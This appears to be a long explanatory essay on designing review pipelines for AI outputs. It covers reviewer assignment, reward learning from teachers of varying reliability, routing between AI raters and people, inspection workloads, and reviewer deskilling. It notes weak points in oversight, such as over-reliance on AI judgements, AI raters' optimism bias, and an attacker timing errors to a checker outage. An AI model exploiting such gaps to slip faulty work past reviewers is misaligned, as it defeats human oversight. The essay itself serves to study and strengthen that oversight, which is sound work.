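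An assignment method has to balance using the reviewer who seems best now against trying others who may be better. Wu and colleagues compared always using the current best estimates with Thompson sampling, which draws each estimate at random from the range the evidence supports. Under Thompson sampling, a reviewer with little history sometimes gets a high estimate and is assigned work that tests it. The two methods performed about equally well, probably because the workload targets ensure that every reviewer keeps getting work.

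However, the targets don't ensure that every reviewer gets every kind of work. B could meet the target by reviewing only code, which would provide no new data on how well B checks medical answers. Reserving some outputs for random assignment would therefore still be useful.

In one experiment, the reviewers were two image classifiers trained on data from different hospitals, and the task was to detect tumours in images from a third. Each classifier was wrong 31% of the time. With the work split equally between them, the method reduced the error rate to about 23%. A benchmark that learned the classifiers' strengths from all the test answers in advance reached 16%. Wu and colleagues attribute the seven-point gap to the method having to learn those strengths while it assigned the work. That probably explains only part of the gap, because the benchmark was also using the answers to the questions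 it was assigning.

The method beat random assignment on all eight datasets, by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points depending on the data and the workload targets. Only one dataset included a person. It paired a neural network with one annotator's recorded answers to 200 images, each repeated ten times, and the gain was 1.3 to 4.2 points. Recorded answers can't show how people would react to being assigned more of one kind of work.

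The larger obstacle for review is that the experiments revealed the correct answer after every decision, whereas in a review pipeline it usually comes only from a seeded error, a gold label or a later check. If 5% of outputs had a known answer, it would take 40,000 outputs to match the 2,000 tasks in the tumour experiment. Reviewers may change a good deal before that many are processed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who join, leave or become less reliable. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes another approach, which estimates how to use an unfamiliar expert from a small set of examples.

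Assigning tasks in batches can improve results, as long as the batches aren't too large. When Wu and colleagues assigned 100 tasks at a time on a banking dataset, results were slightly better than when they assigned tasks one at a time. Very large batches did worse because the system had to wait too long to learn from its mistakes.

### Choosing whom to ask in reward learning

The methods so far choose who reviews each output. A reward-learning system, which estimates the quality of answers from people's comparisons, can also choose when to request a comparison and when it already has enough information. Freedman and colleagues start from the usual model of RLHF comparisons, known as Boltzmann rationality, but give each reviewer r (whom they call a "teacher") a separate rationality $\beta_r$. The probability that reviewer r prefers item i to item j is then $1/(1+e^{-\beta_r[U(i)-U(j)]})$,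 where U is again true quality. They assume that all reviewers want the same things and differ only in how reliably they pick the better item.

Freedman and colleagues build a decision problem, the hidden utility bandit, around this model. At each step, a system either chooses one of several options, each of which produces items of varying quality, or pays a teacher to say which of two items is better. The system benefits from the quality of the items it receives but never sees that quality.

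In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The student values papers on applications at 8, benchmarks at 5 and theory at 1, but the system doesn't know this. At one conference, 80% of the papers are on applications and the rest on theory, for an average value of 6.6. At another, 20% are on applications and the rest on benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If the student valued applications at 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The system therefore has to learn how much more the student values one kind of paper than another, as well as which kind the student values most.

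Active Teacher Selection tracks how likely each possible set of values is. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total benefit after subtracting the teachers' fees, so it weighs accuracy against those fees.

As a simplified case, suppose the system thinks two conferences are equally likely to be the better one, and choosing the right one earns one extra point a day. An expert is right 90% of the time and charges 20 points, while a student is right 60% of the time and charges 2. Without advice, the system has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, so the expert's answer is worth 0.4 points a day and the student's is worth 0.1.

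| Days remaining | Expert's net value | Student's net value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +20 | +8 | Ask the expert |
| 30 | −8 | +1 | Ask the student |
| 10 | −16 | −1 | Ask nobody |

Likewise, in a review pipeline, an expert's verdict is worth more when it will influence thousands of later outputs than when it decides only one.

Freedman and colleagues ran 25 simulations of 1,000 steps on each of 20 versions of the conference problem. Active Teacher Selection earned the most and learned the papers' values most accurately. It beat systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, as most RLHF projects do. But those systems had to learn from a professor with a β of 0.01, who, according to the formula, would prefer an application paper to a theory paper only 52% of the time. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of choosing when to ask.

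A cleaner comparison kept the algorithm but picked the professor at random for each question. This version usually failed to find the best conference, so it mattered which professor the system asked. However, the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, so one answered at random and another almost at random. Reviewers in a real pipeline would probably differ much less, so choosing between them would probably make less difference.

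In a second experiment, the options were vaccines and the "teachers" were three kinds of COVID-19 test. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests were more accurate. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A policy that chose vaccines at random earned slightly more during the trial because it paid for no tests, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Checking may look wasteful in the same way if a company counts only the benefits it gets while it is paying for the checks.

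The method needs to know each teacher's β. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by asking all teachers to compare the same two items, when it is known which is better. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then

$$\hat{\beta} = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right).$$

A teacher who is wrong 20% of the time gets an estimate of 1.39, and one who is wrong 5% of the time gets 2.94. If the difference in quality between the two items is known, dividing the estimate by it gives β. If not, the estimates still show how the teachers compare. In a simulation with two teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell these two teachers apart, but not two of similar ability.

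Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could correlate with age, education or culture, in which case the system would rarely ask some groups of people. Such an error can persist because a person the system never asks has no chance to correct its estimate of them.

### When a less reliable reviewer is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most reliable reviewer is not always the most useful one when the system needs to learn how much better one item is than another, even if all reviewers cost the same.

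Suppose a reviewer compares two answers 20 times, with independent random errors each time. If their β is 10, they will pick the better answer almost every time, whether the difference is 0.5 units or 3. If their β is 1, they will pick it about 12 times when the difference is 0.5 and about 19 times when it is 3. We can therefore estimate the size of the difference from the second reviewer's error rate, but we can learn only which answer is better from the first reviewer's choices.

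Early on, the system benefits most from reliable reviewers because it has little information about which answers are better. Once it has that information, less reliable reviewers can help it estimate how much better those answers are. Barnett and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 21 reviewers, whose reliability (β) ranged from 0 to 4, and 100 comparisons between restaurants. Choosing the most informative reviewer for each comparison gave more accurate results than always choosing the most reliable one, and the β of the chosen reviewers fell as the system learned.

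This advantage depends on mistakes following the formula closely. They have to be random and become more common as the answers get closer in quality. Barnett and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reviewer's β and that β never changes. If a reviewer prefers worse answers because they sound confident, the system can't reliably infer the size of the difference in quality from that reviewer's choices.

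The result also gives no reason to use a weaker reviewer when deciding whether to approve a single output. That decision depends on whether the output has a fault, and a reviewer who is more likely to miss faults provides less evidence about whether there is one. Even in training, asking a reliable person to rate how much better one answer is than another could be simpler than inferring the difference from a less reliable person's mistakes.

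### When no reviewer can verify the output

All the assignment methods above can choose the best available reviewer even when nobody is good enough. Under DeCCaF's second condition, for example, every case goes to someone. A pipeline therefore needs a minimum standard that at least one reviewer must meet. New kinds of output call for caution because early test results can mislead. A reviewer who catches the first three seeded errors could still have a true detection rate as low as 37%.

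If no reviewer meets the standard, the pipeline can split the output into parts, add reviewers or withhold approval. This table compares the options when 20 of 100 outputs are faulty and each available reviewer rejects 10% of outputs regardless of whether they are faulty.

| Policy | Sound outputs approved | Faulty outputs approved | Share of approved outputs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 72 | 18 | 20% |
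| Three reviewers, any of whom can reject | 58 | 15 | 20% |
| Split the output and check what is possible | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| Withhold approval | 0 | 0 | – |

Adding reviewers doesn't help when none of them can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. If their errors are independent, three such reviewers reject more of both than one would. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about a teacher with a β of zero, whose answers contain no information.

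Extra reviewers are more useful if each can detect some faults, but false alarms rise along with detection, as with the three reviewers who each caught 30% of faults. It is usually better to look for someone with different knowledge, who might catch faults that the current reviewers can't see at all.

The figures for splitting assume that the output has four parts and that reviewers can check three of them, catching 90% of the faults in those parts and raising no false alarms. They also assume that a fault is equally likely to be in any one of the four parts or in the connections between them. Reviewers then catch 54% of all faults. They miss the other 46%, and most of those (40% of all faults) are in the unchecked part or the connections, so the pipeline can direct further help there. If the main danger lies in how the parts interact, splitting achieves much less and may give people false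 confidence. Partitioned supervision, in which narrow specialists each rule out one possible answer, also splits a judgment, but it needs a fixed list of answers.

Withholding approval prevents every miss but also gives up every sound output. With one reviewer or three, a fifth of the approved outputs are faulty, so the pipeline should withhold approval if the harm from a faulty output is more than four times the benefit of a sound one. After splitting, that threshold rises to nearly nine times.

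In the fraud experiment, the cautious policy of rejecting every flagged application cost from 22% more than DeCCaF to more than five times as much, depending on the scenario. The gap was smallest when a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm. Even in that scenario, the simulated analysts could tell some fraudulent applications from legitimate ones. If they could not, rejecting everything would have compared better with DeCCaF.

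The pipeline can withhold approval temporarily, until it finds a suitable expert or an automatic test, or approve only the parts that people have checked. In training, it can exclude the output instead of recording a guess as a verdict. This avoids rewarding the model for work that nobody understood, but the model then gets no feedback on some of its most difficult work.

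## Dividing review between AI raters and people

An AI rater, a model that judges other models' outputs, can save reviewers time by judging some outputs for them. It is often more accurate than the people available to hire. People can still improve the review, but only if they are more accurate than the AI rater on some outputs and there is a way to identify those outputs.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

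In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on fact-checking at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The team recruited the experiment's reviewers from Prolific and selected them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

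The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. The team trained it to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations as evidence and judge each claim. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. They used the majority verdict as the AI's rating and the share of attempts with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

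In the first wave, 475 people checked the sentences without help. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), while the AI rater alone scored 87.7%. Having people check every sentence would therefore have lowered accuracy. But the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. The team accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used people's majority vote for the rest. The first row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

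| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI alone | AI and people combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 89.3% |

People added about 30 correct verdicts. Checking the 280 sentences would take roughly 60 to 110 hours with five or six votes per sentence and at the speeds the team recorded, or two to four hours for each extra correct verdict. The AI made about 125 mistakes on sentences that this arrangement did not send to people, so even perfect reviewers would have raised the combined accuracy only to 93.5%.

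Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for choosing it. The 89.3% is therefore probably too high, though perhaps only a little, since they tuned only one number and a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Their later experiments applied the same threshold to new human verdicts but reused the sentences and the AI's ratings, so the threshold still needs a test on new material.

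### Evidence without a verdict

The AI rater can also help the people who take over its low-confidence cases, even though it is less accurate than they are on those cases. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a different group of about 70 people for each. The table shows how often individuals were right about the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What reviewers saw | All sentences | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
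|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is not in the paper but follows from the others. Reviewers who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement did very well when the AI was right but worse than chance when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing the judgement with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the scores on these sentences were low. Search results and quotations shown without a conclusion helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They may have been useful even when the AI was wrong, because a model can find the right source and misread it.

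Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they scored only 64.9% and may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's judgement, so lack of effort is probably not the only cause. Recchia and colleagues found that their participants were similarly drawn towards a model's answers, and attributed this to confirmation bias.

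Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with 264 people to get enough votes per sentence. The majority votes were correct on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, raising combined accuracy to 91.3%, two points above the result with unaided reviewers. But the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before, and the team says practice may explain some of the improvement. In the controlled comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points. The same gain on 280 of 1,918 sentences would add only 0.9 points overall, though voting might increase that gain.

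The controlled result (p = 0.023) is also less certain than it looks, because the study tested nine forms of help. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could be almost one in five. There is much stronger evidence (p < 0.001) that the AI's reasoning and judgement misled people when the AI was wrong.

### When reviewers get better

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of reviewers, who had more practice at this and similar tasks. Individuals working without help scored 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The table gives the combined accuracy with the same threshold and majority votes.

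| What practised reviewers saw | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgement | 89.3% |
| The same, with confidence as well | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the most leading display cut individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Better reviewers lose more accuracy by deferring to the AI. Anyone who copies it on these sentences will score 60.5%, so a reviewer who would otherwise score 67% loses about seven points, and one who would score 74% loses about fourteen.

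These are averages for groups whose membership changed. The people who came back may have been better from the start, so the rise to 82.7% does not show how much any one person learned.

### Which person should take over

Confidence-based routing estimates how reliable the AI is on each sentence, but not which person can judge that sentence. A low-confidence sentence about kidney disease goes to whoever is available, whether a nurse or someone who has never studied biology. Methods that learn to defer among several people, such as that of Alves and colleagues, also estimate which person can judge each item.

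With an estimate of what each reviewer can verify, the threshold could differ from person to person. If the AI's confidence is well calibrated, its ratings with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A reviewer who rates 80% of these sentences correctly should take them over, and one who rates 65% correctly should leave them to the AI. The comparison has to use each reviewer's accuracy on the same kind of sentence, because their overall average will include many easier ones.

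Better matching would raise the combined accuracy by about 1.5 points for every ten points of accuracy it adds on the 280 sentences, up to the ceiling of 93.5%. Going higher would require finding reviewers who can correct the AI on sentences where it is confident and usually right. The best threshold barely moved as the group improved, which suggests that it depends little on average skill. Jain and colleagues did not test thresholds for individual reviewers.

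A per-person estimate could also guide which help each reviewer gets. A pipeline might show evidence to newcomers and nothing to practised reviewers, and it could hide the AI's conclusion from people who tend to copy it. The group results make this plausible, but only an experiment that varies the help according to each person's record could confirm it.

The DeepMind data would support only crude estimates of each reviewer's accuracy. The analysis of the first wave used at most 28 verdicts per person, which gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for someone who is right 75% of the time. Such estimates could identify a reviewer who was guessing, but could not reliably rank most reviewers. Reviewers also rated their confidence in each verdict on a four-point scale, but the team did not use these ratings in its analysis. If the ratings turned out to be informative, the pipeline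 could send a sentence to another person whenever the first reviewer was unsure.

### How much people still have to inspect

Routing saves work only if the AI's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, calculated how much of a model's work a person would have to inspect to keep errors to no more than 1% of the finished work. Four models did six kinds of document work common in financial firms, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking whether balances add up. In the plain setup, the models were asked only for answers. In the second, they were also asked to cite their source and state their confidence for each item, and in the third, to check their own answers as well.

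The calculation assumes that people inspect the least confident answers first. Ahuja chose each cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, a step the DeepMind experiment lacked.

| Setup | Items correct | Share to inspect | Tests in which errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| With self-checking too | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

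About 95% of the items were correct, but people still had to inspect half of them because the stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness. In the second setup, a randomly chosen correct item had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For summaries of long documents, the figure was about 52%.

Choosing the cut-off with hindsight misrepresents the workload. In the second setup, it puts the share to inspect at 40%, and staffing planned on that figure would be too low. With self-checking, it gives 47%, more than the 44% people inspected under the cut-offs chosen in advance. Some of those advance cut-offs were therefore too lenient, which would explain why errors exceeded the limit most often in that setup.

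The 100% figure for the plain setup is probably too pessimistic. With 3.8% of items wrong, inspecting a random 74% of all items would bring the average error rate down to 1%. In the second setup, random inspection would need to cover about 81%, so even a poor confidence signal cut the work by roughly 40%. The study is small, and most of its documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the share of items needing inspection could be higher in practice.

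These figures assume that a person corrects every error they inspect. If 5.2% of items are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, slightly more than 1% of items will still be wrong even if the reviewer inspects everything. No cut-off would then meet the target, and the pipeline's designers would not know this unless they had measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

Confidence scores can also depend heavily on the model's setup. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. The eight setups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of answers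 in one setup and 41.0% in another. The program took the score from a single point in the model's response, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to set the threshold again.

Agreement between the setups did not reliably show that a label was correct. All eight gave the same label to about three quarters of the questions, but 21% of those shared labels differed from the human coders'. The DeepMind team's confidence score measures agreement between repeated attempts by one model, so it can also be high when the model makes the same mistake every time.

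### Where AI raters have little to offer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies the task of picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which, unlike most fact-checking, has no answer to look up. Ten researchers in the field scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident after the discussion. Researchers who had not been part of that discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

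The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but with only 92 pairs, the best of 19 independent guessers would also score close to 60% on average. Its result may still be more than luck, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. It also judged about 69% of pairs correctly where the two proposals answered different research questions. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance.

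Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues instructed the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question, but the models often did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points. A pipeline can average over both orders, as the team did, but this doubles the number of ratings it needs.

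The human result also needs qualifying, because researchers agreed with their colleagues in the other pair only 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five. The discussions seem to have made people's confidence more informative, but not to have brought their views closer to the other pair's in general. The models had no such discussion, and in a LessWrong thread about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over.

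*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a related task, judging the methods of 1,099 machine-learning proposals. Compared with conference reviewers' scores, the models' judgments showed a persistent optimism bias, which in an AI rater lets faulty work through.

If an AI rater is close to chance on every kind of case, confidence-based routing cannot safely assign it any cases. On work like the proposals in TASTE, a single person's verdict is not much better. The most reliable option in this study would be to have two researchers discuss each case and keep only the judgments they were strongly confident about, though this would leave most cases undecided.

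### Spreading human labels across questions

AI raters are much better at some kinds of work than others, so human labels are more useful for some questions than for others. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study how to divide a fixed number of human labels among many questions to get an accurate average for each. For example, a company might want to know what share of its chatbot's answers about each product is faulty. The AI rates many answers, people label a sample of them, and the difference between their labels and the AI's ratings is used to correct the AI's average.

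The number of labels a question needs depends on how much human labels still vary once the AI's ratings have explained what they can. Ye and colleagues call this remaining variance the rectification difficulty, A. If question q has importance w and each label costs c, the best number of labels n follows a square-root rule:

$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}}.$$

In a real survey with 68 questions, A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. Suppose two equally important questions have these two values and 100 labels must be divided between them. The harder question should get about 76 and the easier one 24, which lowers the total squared error by about 21% compared with giving each question 50. The harder question is ten times as difficult but gets only about three times as many labels, because each extra label on a question helps less than the one before.

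Nobody knows in advance how hard each question is, so the method learns this as the labels come in. Each label corrects the estimate for its question and helps show how hard that question is. The next label goes to the question where it could plausibly reduce the error most for its cost, with a more generous estimate of that reduction for questions that have few labels so far. This avoids a separate pilot study. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. In the real survey it saved at most 4.5%, which may not justify the extra complexity. Ye and colleagues find that the savings are largest when questions differ widely in difficulty, importance and cost.

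The square-root rule is for measuring errors, and it can put most labels where a rule for correcting errors would put the fewest. Suppose the DeepMind team had wanted to estimate how often its AI rater was wrong overall. About 7.6% of the ratings above the confidence threshold were wrong, compared with 39.5% of those at or below it, but 85% of the sentences were above it. The rule would put about three quarters of the labels above the threshold, where confidence-based routing never sends ratings to a person. A pipeline needs some labels there to check whether high-confidence ratings are still accurate.

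Ye and colleagues treat human labels as noisy but correct on average, and they do not distinguish between reviewers. If every reviewer overlooks the same fault, the estimates will be wrong no matter how the pipeline allocates labels. If only some overlook it, the average will depend on who did the labelling, and a question could look difficult just because it went to reviewers who disagreed.

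## Keeping skill and its measurement up to date

A verification test measures what one person can verify on one date, using particular tools on one model's outputs. The result can become outdated when the reviewer's skill, the tools or the model changes. Reviewers improve with practice, as some of the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study probably did, and they lose skills they stop using. Even if a reviewer's skill stays the same, they can become less effective when the model changes, as Wen and colleagues found. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn more generally that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

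A pipeline can handle a new model by testing reviewers on that model's outputs before relying on their old scores. Declining reviewer skill is a harder problem because the pipeline's own tools may cause it.

### Why a better checker can weaken its users

Suppose software reviewers work with an automated checker that one day stops working. Gan and Gan model how many errors the reviewers would then catch. In signal detection theory, independent sources of evidence add up if sensitivity is squared, so

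$$d'^2 = B + K + G.$$

B is the evidence that people without special training would pick up, K is what the reviewers' skill adds, and G is what the checker adds. In the main example, G falls to zero when the checker fails.

Reviewer skill improves detection less when the checker is strong. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of sound outputs and B is 0.25. With a weak checker (G = 2.25), the first unit of skill raises the detection rate from 47% to 59%. With a strong checker (G = 16), it raises the rate only from 99.1% to 99.4%. When the checker is unavailable, it raises the rate from 13% to 30%.

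Skill also decays, so the organization has to keep renewing it:

$$K_{\text{next}} = qK + u.$$

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next, and u is the skill that practice and training add. Practice and training add expense, since practice means having people do work that AI could do faster. The organization chooses u to minimize this expense plus the expected harm from missed errors. In the illustration below, the organization loses 15% of its skill each period, and the checker is down 20% of the time. The detection rates assume a long stretch without failures, followed by one long interruption.

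| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Detection, checker working | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker gives its reviewers no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, they catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. The organization starts rebuilding their skill at once, but most of the recovery takes several periods.

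This organization bears the full consequences of missed errors and foresees the loss of skill, yet it still does better on average. Over a long history it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the weakest checker. During interruptions, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. Gan and Gan point out that an attacker who could choose when to introduce errors would wait for the start of an interruption.

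An organization that bears only part of the harm lets its skill fall further. If it used the intermediate checker and bore 30% of the harm, it would catch 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% if it bore all the harm.

Requiring reviewers to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption would cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and about 15% more with the strongest. A quicker but cruder remedy is for reviewers to reject outputs more readily when the checker fails. If reviewers with the strongest checker rejected 20% of sound outputs instead of 5% during a failure, they would immediately catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

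### What the model proves

The percentages above come from a numerical illustration whose parameters Gan and Gan chose rather than estimated from a real organization. Their proofs cover a simpler version, in which the organization makes one decision today and bears the consequences in the next period. They prove that a better checker never leads the organization to build more skill, and leads it to build less if it would otherwise have built some. They also prove that a better checker never reduces the extra cost of meeting a minimum detection rate during interruptions. They solved the many-period illustration by computer and found the same ordering for all three checkers.

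The proofs assume that reviewers' skill adds information even while the checker works, and that an extra unit of skill prevents fewer misses when the checker is better. The second assumption holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or if the working checker and untrained people together would catch at least half the errors. It may not hold for every tool. A checker whose warnings only a specialist can interpret could make skill more valuable, and the organization might then keep more of it.

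If the checker and the reviewers make the same mistakes, their evidence overlaps, and adding K and G overstates what they can detect together. Gan and Gan suggest testing people with and without the checker, then scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If people using the checker do worse than the formula predicts, either the evidence overlaps or they are not fully using the checker's evidence, perhaps because they defer to it. Repeating the checker's own test on current work can also reveal that it has become less reliable.

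### Skill has to last until training takes effect

An organization might plan to retrain its reviewers when the checker fails. But new training doesn't help with decisions that people have to make before it takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, the organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% each period, and gets the first benefit from new training four periods after the interruption begins. Existing skill therefore has to cover the present decision and the next three. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To be at 1 for the fourth decision, it has to start at

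$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372.$$

With a training delay of L periods, the required starting level is the target divided by $q^{L-1}$. This result is also proved, and unlike the others, it doesn't depend on how the organization weighs costs. The 10% loss and the four-period delay are assumptions.

These units are squared sensitivities, so they are easier to understand as detection rates. Catching 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a skill level of 8.31, if untrained people again contribute 0.25. A team that starts at that level would catch only about 81% of errors by the fourth decision. It would have to start by catching about 96% to still catch 90% by then.

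The reserve can be smaller if trainees are due to qualify during the interruption, or if checking without the tool restores reviewers' skill. The organization can also delay decisions or suspend the service until it has enough skilled reviewers.

Applying the formula requires measuring q, which is difficult over short intervals. For the organization with the intermediate checker, one period without practice or training would lower K by 0.37. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates one reviewer's d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, more than twice that loss. Even if 40 reviewers took the test before and after that period, the change in their average score would be only about twice its standard error. It makes more sense to measure decay over longer intervals and pool results across people.

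### What happened to unaided colonoscopies

The closest evidence comes from doctors who look for polyps in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using an AI system that highlights possible polyps on the screen. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

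The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than before its introduction, but after adjustment this difference could be due to chance.

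Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so these figures aren't detection rates in the sense used for reviewers. The share would also fall if fewer patients had adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

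Workload could also explain some of the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and a few months of partial automation would probably not have erased much of what they knew. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would call for a remedy other than training, which does little for someone who still knows what to look for but is looking less carefully.

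A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in each period.

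| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the interval for the before-and-after comparison runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a modest loss is still possible. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and most of them were learning the job throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

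The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear some time after people stop using the AI. The first day of an outage in a review pipeline is more like the Polish study, because the reviewers are still used to the tool. Tests of unaided checking should therefore take place during periods of ordinary work with the tool, not after weeks of preparation without it.

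### Rules for reactor operators, pilots and AI overseers

Some industries already require workers to keep practising and being tested to stay qualified. Under the US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

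An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. There is some evidence that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. A pipeline should therefore record when a reviewer last did a particular kind of checking unaided, as well as how many years they have worked in the field.

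Practice needs to be measured as well as encouraged. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

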